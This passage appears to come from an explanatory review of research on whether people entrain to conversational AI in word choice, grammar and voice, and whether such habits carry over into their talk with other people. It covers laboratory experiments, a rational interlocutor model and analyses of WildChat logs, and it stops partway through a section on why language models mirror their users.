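# Do conversational AI systems change how their users speak and treat other people?

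## What it means for a machine to change how people speak

Conversational AI systems, often called chatbots or assistants, are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer people in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People who talk to each other tend to pick up one another's words, grammar and manner of speaking, which psychologists call entrainment (or alignment, convergence or accommodation). Now that chatbots are part of daily life, researchers have begun to ask whether people entrain to them as well, and whether any effect carries over into users' dealings with other people.

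For example, someone might ask an assistant about a photograph of a kitchen table and get a reply that mentions a "mug". The user, who would normally say "cup", writes "mug" in the next message, and that afternoon they ask a colleague to pass the mug. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used this pair of words in an experiment that a later section describes.

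A case like this can support four different claims, which need quite different amounts of evidence. The most modest is adaptation during the conversation, where the user writes "mug" in the message after the assistant does. A transcript is enough to show this if there is some way to know that the user would otherwise have written "cup". Showing carry-over requires evidence that the user says "mug" later, when talking to a person without the assistant. It also requires a comparison with similar people whose assistant said "cup", because plenty of people say "mug" anyway.

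Norm transfer is the carry-over of manners, expectations or standards of judgement. The mug case is not an example, because a person can borrow words without coming to expect anything new of other people. Norm transfer would occur if a user got used to an assistant that answers at any hour and takes no offence at bare commands, and then lost patience with a colleague who needed time to answer, or stopped saying "please" in the office. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, suggests that companions could change how available and attentive people expect a partner to be, much as email changed how quickly people expect a co-worker to reply. This is a conjecture based on users' accounts of their own relationships. Even a measured change in one person's manners would not be a new social norm, which exists only when a group holds its members to it.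 *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) draws the same distinction between behaviour that carries over and behaviour that has become an institution.

The most ambitious claim is that a whole population speaks differently from how it would have spoken without chatbots. Carry-over in individuals is not enough to produce this. If users took different words from different partners, the changes would largely cancel out, so the language at large shifts only when many people are pushed the same way. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* that users may converge on a model's style, which comes from statistical averaging over many people's language, and lose some of the variety that comes with age, gender or a multilingual background. They are not sure that a single such style exists. People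 can also pick up a word from text that a model drafted for someone else, or from a colleague who uses a chatbot, so a rise in a word's frequency doesn't show how the word spread.

### How people entrain to each other

In the best-known demonstration, described in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) had pairs of Glasgow undergraduates play a computer game from separate rooms. Each player had to steer a marker to a goal through a maze of boxes joined by paths, and could see only their own marker. Gates blocked some of the paths. To change the gates, a stuck player had to get the partner to step onto a particular box. Only the stuck player could see which box that was, so the two had to keep telling each other where they were.

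In 56 maze games, 29 pairs of players gave 1,396 descriptions of a position, which fell into four types. The most common, at 37 per cent, was a route ("go two along and two up"). Players also gave a grid reference such as "C 4", named a line of boxes and then a place on it, or picked out a shape in the maze and located themselves within it. Partners came to describe the maze in the same way, which was largely unrelated to how other pairs described it. Garrod and Anderson could compare 20 pairs across two games. In 10 of these pairs, the partners shared a main type of description in the first game, and in 19 they did in the second. A little under 30 per cent of pairs would have agreed by chance.

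Players also came to agree on what words meant. One pair used "row" only for vertical lines of boxes, while another used it only for horizontal ones. In one game a player compared a limb sticking out of the maze to a car's right indicator, and soon both players were referring to the top, middle and bottom "right indicator". Players rarely discussed these meanings openly. Garrod and Anderson found open negotiation in 15 games, and in 9 of those it came only after the pair had finished a whole game. Only 59 per cent of the descriptions players gave after negotiating matched the scheme they had negotiated. Garrod and Anderson proposed that speakers follow a simpler rule, phrasing each description according to the interpretation that made sense of their partner's last one. If both players do this, they arrive at a common scheme without either having to work out what the other knows.

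Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark interpreted this kind of agreement differently. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) recounts their 1996 experiments, in which one person described picture cards so that another could lay them out in the same arrangement. When the cards showed several shoes, "shoe" was ambiguous, so pairs settled on terms such as "pennyloafer". They often kept saying "pennyloafer" even when a later set had only one shoe. Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a tacit agreement between two people to view a thing in a certain way. The listener joins the pact by accepting the word without question.

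A pact holds between the people who made it. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan contrast this idea with precedent, in which a word has simply become associated with an object. Listeners do have difficulty when a partner abandons a term the two have been using. However, in *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication* (2006), Pickering and Garrod note that Brennan and Clark's speakers often tried the old term on a new partner first and changed it only after that partner reacted. They also describe many shared expressions as temporary routines, which both speakers may drop once the conversation is over.

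This is the baseline from human conversation for judging the mug example. Much entrainment between people is local, and a term used with one partner may not carry over to the next. But "mug" is more likely to persist than "right indicator" because it is an ordinary word that any colleague understands, so the speaker won't have to return to "cup" to avoid confusion.

### Three explanations and their predictions for a machine

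Pickering and Garrod favour priming, the automatic process by which a word or structure just heard becomes easier to produce. Understanding a word activates it in memory, and the word stays easier to produce until the activation fades. A 1982 study shows how little thought this takes. Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned shopkeepers and asked, in Dutch, either "What time does your shop close?" or "At what time does your shop close?" Shopkeepers tended to match the wording, answering "five o'clock" to the first question and "at five o'clock" to the second, though the extra word had no obvious benefit for either party. Other evidence also suggests that the process is automatic. People who repeat words aloud as they hear them also copy the sound of the speaker's voice, more closely when they respond at once, and children of two or three already imitate grammar. In a later book chapter,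 *The Challenge of Dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod add that speakers are typically unaware of the process.

Branigan and colleagues reason that if priming were the only cause of entrainment, people would entrain to a machine about as much as to a person, whatever they believed about the machine, as long as they gave both the same attention.

According to the theory of audience design, speakers shape what they say to suit what they think the listener can understand. In one experiment, people describing postcards of New York used bare place names for a listener they took to be a New Yorker and fuller descriptions for anyone else. Reusing the listener's own words is a safe choice on this view, since someone who has just produced a word presumably knows it. Native English speakers have even adopted a foreign speaker's "the chair that can go back and forth" in place of "rocking chair" when the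 foreigner was struggling to understand them. If the theory is right, people should reuse a computer's words most when they think it is bad at language, and more than they would reuse a human's. The difference should shrink if the computer gives signs of understanding.

These beliefs make up a partner model, a speaker's picture of who the partner is and how well the partner understands. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, divide it into the partner's identity, which shapes what the speaker expects the partner to mean and how the speaker expects the partner to phrase it; how reliably the partner turns meanings into words and back; and how much the partner knows. In their model, the speaker chooses wording by weighing how well this partner will understand it against the effort of producing it. This matters for chatbots because the prediction of stronger entrainment with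 computers dates from a time when people could safely assume that computers understood language poorly. A user who thinks a chatbot can follow almost anything has no communicative reason to prefer "mug" to "cup". If that user entrains anyway, priming or a social motive is the more likely cause.

Social accounts explain entrainment by people's wish to be liked or to belong. Using a different word from one's partner can sound like a correction, and repeating the partner's word can show fellow feeling. Waitresses also got bigger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word than when they paraphrased them. With a machine, this kind of entrainment should depend on how far the user treats it as someone with feelings to consider. Branigan and colleagues saw no reason for anyone to value a computer's company above a person's, so they expected people to entrain to computers no more than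 to other people, and less if they valued computers less as company. That assumption may not hold for people who are attached to an AI companion.

These causes can work together, and their relative influence may vary between aspects of language. Branigan and colleagues expect beliefs to matter more for word choice, which carries meaning and is open to conscious decision, than for grammar. Finding that people entrain to a chatbot therefore doesn't show why they do. To isolate the effect of beliefs, an experimenter can keep the partner's words identical and change only what the speaker believes about the partner.

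### Manners taken to the machine and manners brought back

The social account is plausible for machines only if people already treat computers as company to some degree. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that they do. Their thesis, now known as "computers are social actors", is that people respond automatically to social cues from a computer, using habits they learned with other people. Branigan and colleagues list some of the supporting findings. People avoided criticising a computer directly, as they would with a person. They did more and better work for a computer that had helped them on an earlier task. They also rated a computer more highly, and judged it more similar to themselves, when its work and theirs were interdependent than when it was merely present.

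All of this concerns the manners people bring to machines, whereas norm transfer would carry habits formed with machines into the treatment of people. A later section examines the norm leakage hypothesis, a recent version of this idea. Nass's thesis makes such transfer easier to imagine but does not show that it happens. If people use one set of manners with everybody, computers included, then hours of practice on a computer might change those manners. But people also speak differently to different listeners. Adults who use baby talk with an infant do not usually use it at work, and a user may well be curt only with chatbots.

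At least among humans, conversational style can affect how people treat third parties. In 2004, Rick van Baaren and colleagues found that people who had just been mimicked were more helpful and generous, including towards people who had taken no part in the exchange.

### From one conversation to a habit

On its own, none of the three explanations of entrainment does much to show why a user would still say "mug" that afternoon. Activation left over from priming would affect speech to any listener, but it should fade. Audience design gives no reason to say "mug" to a colleague who understands "cup", and the wish to please the assistant is irrelevant once the user is talking to someone else. A lasting habit needs some further mechanism, and researchers have proposed two.

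A lasting change in word choice could come from entrenchment, the strengthening of a word in long-term memory through repeated exposure. Pickering and Garrod give each word in a person's mental vocabulary a level of activation. In the long run, that level depends partly on how often the person encounters the word, but within a conversation, recent use has a strong effect. Encountering "mug" once raises its activation for a while. Encountering it many times over weeks could raise it permanently, and the person would then use the word without any prompt, probably without knowing where they picked it up. To distinguish entrenchment from leftover priming, an experimenter has to let time pass or change the setting, then check whether the person still uses the word.

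The usual concept for manners is behavioural spillover, which comes from research on health and environmental policy. Dolan and Galizzi (2015), in *Like ripples on a pond*, apply it to two different behaviours that occur in sequence and share an underlying motive, conscious or not. In promoting spillover, the second behaviour works in the same direction as the first, as when a user who snaps at an assistant later snaps at a colleague. In the other two kinds, it works in the opposite direction. Someone who has been patient with a frustrating chatbot may feel entitled to be short with the next person (permitting spillover), and someone ashamed of having sworn at it may be kinder than usual (purging spillover). The studies they review include all three kinds, so we can't assume that rudeness to machines leads to rudeness to people. An average effect near zero could also hide some users becoming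 ruder and others kinder. The concept fits manners better than vocabulary, because saying "mug" to an assistant and then to a person is the same behaviour repeated.

Books, newspapers and television have also spread words, but they do not converse, and they give everyone the same sentences. A chatbot varies its wording, but as Yakura and colleagues point out, its replies all come from one underlying distribution, so the same tendencies keep recurring. A few companies' models now talk with hundreds of millions of people, which gives a word that one model tends to use an unusually large number of chances to catch on.

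## Laboratory experiments on adapting to a machine during a conversation

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments that used a picture game to test whether people's beliefs about a partner change how much they adopt its word choices. On some turns the participant picked out a picture that the partner had named, and on others the participant did the naming. Many objects have two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach", so an experimenter can have the partner use one and see which the participant uses later.

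Participants believed they were playing with either another person or a computer, but a script supplied all the partner's responses. They tended to call an object by the name their partner had used, both when they typed and when they spoke. They did so more with a supposed computer than with a supposed person, and more with a computer that the experimenters presented as less capable. A slight cue about the computer's ability was enough to produce this last effect. Wu and Cai describe a 2006 experiment by Jamie Pearson and colleagues in which a start-up screen introduced a program as either basic or advanced. People reused more of the program's words when they thought it was basic, although it behaved identically in both cases.

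Audience design predicts this pattern. Priming alone can't easily explain it, because participants encountered the same words whichever partner they thought they had. There is also no obvious social reason to try harder to please a basic computer than an advanced one.

People make the same adjustment for other people who might not understand them. Wu and Cai describe an experiment in which Cai, Sun and Zhao (2021) had Mandarin speakers play an online naming game with recordings of a voice presented as a native adult, a child or a non-native adult. Participants reused more of the names given by the supposed child and non-native adult than by the supposed native adult, and neither the speed nor the memorability of the recordings explained the difference. So the extra entrainment to computers was probably a response to a partner that seemed weak at language, and would not occur with every machine.

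Some of this adjustment depends on whether the partner needs to understand. In an experiment by Zhang and Cai (2026), a partner always described people in pictures by their appearance, calling a doctor "the white coat". Participants then did the same with new pictures, such as describing a lawyer as "wearing a tie", and did so more when the partner was a child or a non-native speaker. This difference shrank when a staged technical failure kept the partner from hearing them. Zhang and Cai concluded that people adjust partly without thinking and partly as a strategy for being understood.

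There are exceptions. When native and non-native speakers matched picture cards in unscripted conversation, they converged on shared expressions about as much as pairs of native speakers did. In typed dialogue, language learners have adapted their language more to native than to non-native partners, possibly because they treat native speakers as models of good usage. A user who thinks a chatbot writes better than they do could copy it for the same reason, even if they were sure it would understand their own words.

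### Grammar, and a conflicting result for words

Grammar gives speakers less reason to adapt deliberately, since a listener who understands "give the waitress the apple" will almost certainly understand "give the apple to the waitress". For *Syntactic alignment between computers and people* (2003), Branigan, Pickering and colleagues had participants play a typed game with a program that they believed was either a person or a computer. According to Zellou and Cohn's *Top-down effect of apparent humanness on vocal alignment* (2020), participants adapted their grammar to the program's in both cases, but did so more when they thought it was a computer.

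*Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices* (Cowan, Branigan and colleagues, 2015) reports a different result with speech. Participants took turns describing pictures with a person, a computer with a humanlike voice or a computer with a robotic voice. A researcher controlled the computer remotely. In one experiment the pictures showed someone giving something to someone else, and the partner described them either as "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" or as "the cowboy offering the robber the banana". Without prompting, English speakers use the first form about 60 per cent of the time, so neither sounds odd.

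The other experiment used coloured and patterned shapes, which people describe with phrases like "the red circle" about 95 per cent of the time. Here the partner sometimes said "the circle that's red". Cowan and colleagues reasoned that people would notice such an unusual phrase and might then decide whether to adopt it based on their view of the partner. Participants picked up the unusual phrasing, as well as both ways of describing the cowboy, but how much they did so did not depend on whether the partner was a person or a computer, or on which voice the computer had.

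In separate ratings, people judged the robotic voice to be less competent, more basic and less flexible than the humanlike one. These beliefs had no detectable effect on the grammar people used, which fits an explanation based on priming.

The same was true of words. In *Let's Talk about Dialogue*, Cowan reports that people reused a computer's words about as much as a person's, and that the type of computer voice made no difference. This conflicts with the 2011 results. Cowan suggests that beliefs about a partner may affect entrainment only when the partner's limits become obvious, for example after an error, or when a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, as in an emergency. That can't be the whole explanation, because a start-up screen was enough to produce an effect in Pearson's experiment. Telling people a program is basic may affect them more than letting them infer it from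 a robotic voice. But that wouldn't explain why Cowan found no difference between human and computer partners, since participants knew which they were talking to, and this had mattered in 2011. Cowan's result doesn't prove that there is no difference, but the effect of a computer partner on word choice was evidently less dependable than the 2011 experiments alone would suggest.

### Imitating a device and speaking clearly for it

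People also imitate the sound of a partner's voice. Researchers usually study this with word shadowing, in which a participant reads words aloud, then hears recordings of the same words and repeats them. If the repetitions are closer to the recordings than the first readings were, the participant has imitated the voice.

In *Imitating Siri* (2019), Cohn, Ferenc Segedin and Zellou had ten students repeat twelve uncommon words, such as "chime" and "wren", right after hearing them in four voices. Two were the male and female American voices of Apple's voice assistant Siri, and two were recordings of a man and a woman. Thirty other people then listened to a student's earlier and later versions of a word and chose the one that sounded more like the voice the student had heard. The students imitated Siri less than they imitated the human speakers. For the female Siri voice, the listeners' choices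 were no better than chance.

The students imitated male voices more than female ones, in both the human and the Siri recordings. Cohn and colleagues took this as a sign that people apply some of the same social habits to devices as to people. But the study used only one male and one female voice of each kind, so the difference could come from these particular voices. The statistical analysis also accounted for differences between the thirty listeners but not between the ten students, so it supports only weak conclusions about speakers in general.

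Other experiments support the main result. According to Zellou and Cohn, Snyder and colleagues found in 2019 that people matched their vowel length more closely to a human speaker's than to Siri's. Raveh and colleagues found that people adjusted their voices less to match a voice assistant than to match a person.

The *Imitating Siri* experiment could not show whether students were responding to the idea of a device or to the sound of a synthetic voice. Zellou and Cohn separated these two factors in an experiment with 92 students, 53 of whom heard only human recordings and 39 only synthetic voices made by Amazon. Each student heard four voices, two labelled as people and shown with a photograph, and two labelled as devices and shown with a picture of an Amazon Echo speaker. Across the experiment, each voice appeared under both labels.

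Students matched the vowel length of a synthetic voice more closely when they thought it came from a device than when they thought it came from a person. They imitated a human voice less when it was labeled as a device, so imitation was lower whenever the label was false. These results don't fit the explanation that people simply hold back from imitating anything they think is a device, because the device label would then have reduced imitation of both kinds of voice. Zellou and Cohn suggest that people react badly to a mismatch between what they see and what they hear. If so, making a synthetic voice pass for a person would not necessarily lead users to imitate it more.

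People also change their speech for devices in ways other than imitating them. *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments* (Cohn and Zellou, 2021) reports an experiment in which 53 students read sentences such as "The word is bat" to a recording of either a woman or Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The recording replied "I think I heard bat" or, in half of the trials, "I'm not sure I understood. I think I heard bought or bat." The student then repeated the sentence. Because the two partners followed the same script and made the same number of errors, any difference in the students' speech must have come from who they thought was listening or from the sound of the two voices.

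The students spoke more slowly to Alexa, at a higher pitch and with more variation in pitch. These effects were very small, with estimates of about 0.03 of a syllable per second for speed and 0.03 of a semitone for pitch (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys). The students did not speak more loudly to Alexa. Two earlier analyses did find louder speech, but they used conversations in which people set up appointments and took a quiz with the device, and Cohn and Zellou point out that the speakers' distance from the device could explain the difference. Their own students wore head-mounted microphones and heard both partners through headphones.

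Imitation can't explain the change in pitch. Alexa's voice was lower and less varied than the woman's, so students who imitated it would have spoken in a lower, flatter voice, but they spoke in a higher, more varied one. They also slowed down and raised their pitch after an error by either partner, which suggests that they spoke this way to be understood. People who are trying to speak clearly adopt whatever form they think a struggling listener needs, even if this takes them further from how the listener talks.

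People can also speak clearly to a listener without feeling affection for it. Wu and Cai cite a comparison in which people used a high, affectionate voice with both babies and pets but pronounced their vowels more distinctly only for the babies. Similarly, users may articulate carefully for a voice assistant without feeling attached to it. They would have no reason to keep doing so with a colleague who hears them well, but a pronunciation or word picked up from the assistant could in principle stay with them.

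### Experiments with fluent machines

The picture games predate large language models, and the voice assistants in the shadowing studies mostly handled short commands and questions. None of the recent experiments described here repeats the 2011 naming game with a current chatbot, but they give some indirect evidence on whether the extra entrainment fades once people stop doubting a machine's language ability.

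In *Artificial influence* (2025), which Wu and Cai discuss, Li found that people reused less of the same confederate's grammar when they believed the confederate (a partner working for the experimenter) was artificial. This reverses the 2003 result for grammar, but attitudes to computers may not explain the change, because the earlier game was typed and Li's was spoken, and Cowan and colleagues had already found no computer effect on grammar in speech. There is also no sign in logs of real chats, which the next section examines, that users entrain more to language models than people do to each other.

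Dunn and Cai (2025) studied a different habit, using unnecessary detail, such as writing "the blue square" when there is only one square on the screen. In three typed experiments, participants thought their partner was either a person or a computer, and the partner either always or never included such detail. Participants included more of it when the partner did. Wu and Cai report that this entrainment was about equally strong with both kinds of partner in all three experiments. In one of them, participants also gave the supposed computer more unnecessary detail overall, whether or not it included such detail itself.

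These results suggest that people can make allowances for a computer without entraining to it more than they would to a person. Dunn and Cai think the results differ from those of 2011 because people copy a partner's level of detail largely automatically, but choose names partly in a deliberate attempt to be understood.

People do not necessarily take on the general style of a real chatbot. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people used a GPT-4.1 chatbot to find an embassy on a map. Each person was randomly assigned a friendly version, which was warm and encouraging, or a direct one, which gave brief instructions. The friendly version wrote longer messages, but its users did not. There was also no clear sign that users adopted its positive words or moved closer to its style on a measure designed to ignore topic.

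The chatbot's tone affected how satisfied users were with the conversation and how well they did in it, although it did not detectably change how they wrote. Users of the friendly version were more satisfied, by about 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76 per cent of them found the embassy, compared with 62 per cent of those who used the direct version.

Derner and colleagues did find narrower similarities. They sorted the words into 37 grammatical and topical categories and compared how often each user and their chatbot used words from each one. The two rates were reliably correlated in 15 categories. The strongest correlations were for words about work (0.43) and numbers (0.39), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for pronouns was weaker, and users whose chatbot used many conjunctions tended to use fewer themselves.

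The correlations are weaker evidence of entrainment than the comparison between the two versions. A chatbot bases each reply on what the user has written, so it may have been following the user. The topic could also explain some of the similarity, since both sides will use numbers when discussing how many streets to cross. Only the comparison between versions varied the chatbot's behaviour at random, and there the users' language hardly changed. But the task lasted at most eight minutes, so slower changes remain possible.

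A chatbot can also affect what people say by changing how often and how long each side speaks. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 university students of German play spot-the-difference in German, once with a classmate and once with a voice chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The students took an average of 22.2 turns with the chatbot and 66.5 with a classmate. Their turns with the chatbot were longer, at 18 words instead of 12, but they spoke for 37 per cent of the session, compared with 48 per cent with a classmate. The chatbot took up more of the time even though the researchers had told it to keep each turn to one or two sentences.

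Because it talked so much, the chatbot introduced an average of about 80 words that a student hadn't used in an earlier solo description, while a classmate introduced 36. Students took up 9 per cent of the chatbot's new words and 16 per cent of the classmate's. Once Scheinberg and colleagues allowed for the number of new words and how much each student spoke, they found no reliable difference in uptake between the partners. A student might therefore pick up more words from a chatbot just because it offers more of them.

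Students reused more grammar from the chatbot than from a classmate, and the amount of input did not explain the difference. Scheinberg and colleagues looked for phrases such as "einen Teppich" ("a carpet"), where the article must match the gender and case of the noun. They counted a phrase when a student used it for the first time shortly after the partner had. Even when the researchers counted only the partner's last fifteen such phrases, students reused 5.2 with the chatbot and 3.2 with a classmate. They think the chatbot's complete, regular sentences were easier to copy than a classmate's fragments and restarts.

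This measure does not isolate grammar the way the cowboy pictures did. To count as reuse, a student's phrase had to contain the same noun as the partner's, and both partners were describing the same haunted house, so some matches would have occurred anyway. The experiment also doesn't test beliefs about machines, because the classmates were learners themselves and the students could often see them. It does show that people can copy a fluent chatbot more than a human partner in the short term, for reasons unrelated to whether they think it will understand them.

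When other people are present, they may influence a speaker more than the machine does. *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 groups of adults and 10 families talking with an animated alien that asked about their lives at university or school. A human operator chose each of the alien's lines from a prepared set. The adults' voices were more alike in pitch, loudness and emotional tone within a single exchange than across different exchanges. Neither adults nor families showed this matching with the alien.

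The children, aged 8 to 14, did change over the whole session. Their speech became more like the alien's on a measure taken from a speech-recognition model, which Mehlman and colleagues expected to reflect mainly what people said. Their loudness became less like the alien's because they got louder, perhaps as they grew more confident. This result is tentative because only ten families took part. Another possible explanation for the adults' similarity to each other is that the question they were answering amused or bored them all. People also had less reason to talk like the alien because it asked the questions and they answered them.

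### A model of what speakers believe about a partner

People can entrain more to a computer they think is basic than to a person, but they can entrain the same amount or less to a partner they think is a fluent AI. Wu and Cai offer an explanation for this difference in their rational interlocutor model, which holds that people taking part in a conversation (interlocutors) make the best use of what they believe about their partner.

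Their partner model consists of three beliefs, called identity, fidelity (how reliably the partner connects words with meanings) and knowledge. Identity matters when, for example, a British speaker uses "bonnet" for part of a car and an American uses it for a hat. Knowledge matters because a medically absurd remark would surprise us more from an experienced doctor than from a first-year student.

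A listener who hears an utterance *u* has to work out the intended message *m*. In the model, the probability of each possible message depends on how likely the partner would be to express it that way and how likely they were to mean it in the first place:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

Fidelity affects P(u | m), the probability of an utterance given the message. If a partner's fidelity is 0.9, nine utterances in ten are close to the normal form for the message, and one in ten is unrelated to it. In one of Wu and Cai's illustrations, an utterance favours one meaning over another by about seventy to one when fidelity is 0.92, but by only about four to one when it is 0.18. The listener therefore relies less on a low-fidelity partner's exact words and more on what the partner probably meant.

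A speaker has the opposite task. The message is fixed, and the speaker chooses the utterance that gives the largest value of

log P(m | u) + log P(u)

Here P(m | u) is the probability that the partner will recover the message, and P(u) reflects how natural the utterance is for the speaker and how appropriate it is for this partner. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of these two probabilities is the same as maximizing their product.

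The user in the earlier example normally says "cup" but has just seen the assistant write "mug". If "cup" comes to mind twice as readily, it gets a weight of 2 and "mug" gets a weight of 1. If the user thinks a basic program has a 90 per cent chance of understanding "mug" and a 40 per cent chance of understanding "cup", then "mug" scores 0.9 and "cup" scores 0.8, so the user says "mug". If the user thinks a chatbot has a 99 per cent chance of understanding either word, "mug" scores 0.99 and "cup" scores 1.98, so the user goes back to "cup". These invented numbers show how the same rule can produce entrainment to a basic program but not to a fluent chatbot.

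Under this model, the computer effect would weaken because people's expectations of computers have changed. People in the older experiments thought a basic computer had low fidelity, whereas Wu and Cai propose that people now see language models as having high fidelity but less reliable knowledge. They cite recordings of brain activity by Rao and colleagues (2025), who told readers that sentences came from either a language model or a person. Implausible words produced a smaller response when readers thought a language model had written them, as if readers partly expected factual mistakes. Grammatical errors also produced a larger late response when readers thought they came from a language model, as if these errors were unexpected.

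When a machine understands people well, they have no extra incentive to reuse its words, but priming should still work as it does with any partner. The model therefore fits Dunn and Cai's finding that people entrained equally to partners they believed were computers and partners they believed were human. Li's finding that people entrained less to a partner they believed was an AI is harder to explain with this model. People might have slightly less incentive to entrain if they believe an AI understands them even better than a person would, but most choices of grammar carry little risk of misunderstanding anyway. The social account offers a simpler explanation, that people may care less about building rapport with a machine.

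Cowan's results are a problem for the idea that extra entrainment to computers has simply declined over time. As early as 2015, people reused a computer's words no more than a person's, even though they rated a robotic voice as less competent than a humanlike one. If low fidelity were enough to produce extra entrainment, the robotic voice should have produced it.

Voice assistants also challenge the model's assumption that a partner has the same fidelity when speaking and when listening. Alexa produces well-formed sentences, but people who expect it to mishear them may still speak slowly and carefully. Wu and Cai acknowledge that the assumption may fail for artificial partners, and they describe a way to test it. If the assumption holds, people who have learned to distrust a partner's exact wording should also take more care when speaking to that partner. If they don't, even though fidelity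 affects listening and speaking separately, the model needs one fidelity for the partner's speaking and another for its listening.

The model also makes other testable predictions. Describing a partner as an expert or a novice should mainly change how people react to implausible content, while the strength of the partner's accent should mainly affect how they react to errors of form. As a partner becomes less able to understand, speakers should give fuller descriptions up to a point and then shorter ones, because extra words are wasted on someone who understands almost nothing. If descriptions instead kept getting fuller, that would be evidence against the model.

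The most direct way to test whether people reuse a chatbot's words because they doubt its understanding would be to repeat the 2011 naming game and ask participants how well they thought their partner understood language. If people who considered a chatbot fully fluent still reused its words more than those of a partner they believed was human, such doubts could not be the reason. It would also count against this explanation if making people doubt the chatbot's understanding did not increase reuse.

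Researchers should collect these ratings separately from the measure of entrainment. The model also includes a partner weight, from 0 to 1, for how much someone takes a particular partner into account. At 0, people's beliefs about the partner don't affect what they say. A researcher who chose the partner weight and the fidelity after seeing the results could make the model fit a strong computer effect, a weak one or none.

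## How people address chatbots in everyday use

In laboratory studies, researchers set the task and often chose the partner's words. Logs of real chats show what people do when they have their own reasons for using a chatbot. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured entrainment in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The sample included up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Each conversation had two to ten exchanges, each made up of a user's message and ChatGPT's reply.

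For comparison, Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people. DailyDialog has everyday conversations that come from language learning rather than spontaneous talk. The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus has online chats in which people asked each other for help with the Ubuntu operating system, much as many now ask ChatGPT for technical help.

The measure compares how often a reply contains a word when the partner has just used it with how often replies contain that word in general:

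P(reply has the word | partner's message had it) − P(reply has the word)

If users write "function" in 10 per cent of their replies overall, a score of 0.141 means that they write it in about 24 per cent of replies to messages in which ChatGPT used it. A score of zero means that they are no more likely than usual to write it in those replies, and a negative score means that they are less likely.

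Blevins calculated scores for 100 common English nouns, each with at least one synonym, so that using the noun represented a choice of word. Blevins also scored nine classes of function words, the small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and negations that people use largely without thinking. These scores were based on whether a reply contained any word from the class. The average English scores were as follows.

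| Who is replying | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People in the Ubuntu chats | 0.103–0.104 | 0.020–0.022 |
| ChatGPT | 0.442 | 0.068 |

By this measure, users adapted their language to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt theirs to each other, while ChatGPT adapted to its users far more. ChatGPT's average scores were higher than users' in all eight languages. For nouns, users' scores ranged from 0.107 to 0.144 and ChatGPT's from 0.360 to 0.590.

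Negation was an exception. Users scored 0.081 for mirroring words such as "not", while scores in both human collections were close to zero. Blevins suggests that users may have been responding to ChatGPT's own strong tendency to mirror negation (0.213).

Blevins thinks that once a system writes coherently, the largely unconscious processes behind entrainment work as they would with a person. In 2021 Bhatt and Rios found that people adapted differently to bots than to other people, but the bots in their study often gave incoherent replies. Blevins's view is compatible with Wu and Cai's idea that people have no extra incentive to copy a machine once they trust it to understand them.

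The scores are only a rough guide to entrainment. Two partners discussing a program will both write "code" because of the topic. Length also matters, because the measure records only whether a word appears, and a long message has room for more words. Blevins's totals work out to about 430 words and punctuation marks per exchange in the English WildChat sample, compared with about 40 in the Ubuntu chats and 28 in DailyDialog. The nouns also differed, with "code" on the WildChat list and "dinner" on the DailyDialog one. The close match between users and the human baselines could therefore be partly a coincidence.

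The ChatGPT conversations also came only from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed. The data for the other seven languages show that ChatGPT mirrors its users more than they mirror it, but they can't show whether users treat it as they would a person, because both collections of conversations between people are in English.

### Whether users converge further as a conversation goes on

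Blevins found no consistent change over the course of a conversation. The study looked at nouns and function words separately, for users and for ChatGPT, in eight languages. Of the 32 resulting trends, 10 were statistically significant, and these included both rises and falls.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, which analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. The model adapted mostly in its first reply, whereas users gradually became more like the model in their use of personal pronouns, but not in their use of word categories related to the topic. In 500 conversations between people, similarity tended to fall over time, though one of the two statistical tests was borderline.

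Chen and colleagues asked whether users became more like their own chatbot than like one from another conversation, while Blevins asked how strongly each message reflected the one before it. Blevins points out that both results could be right, because someone who picks up words at a steady rate can become more and more like their partner without the rate increasing. But the gradual change appeared only in pronouns, so it is weak evidence that long conversations make people write like a chatbot in general.

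### Why models mirror their users

Some of ChatGPT's mirroring is required by the task. If someone asks it to improve a paragraph, the reply should reuse most of the paragraph's nouns. But models also mirror people in ordinary dialogue. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen openly available models take over one speaker's part in DailyDialog conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. They then compared each generated line with the one it replaced.

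In 38 of the 48 combinations of a model and a set of dialogues, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the original speaker had. In 30, they matched the length of the previous line more closely. In the radio interviews, however, models often reused fewer words than the real speakers did.

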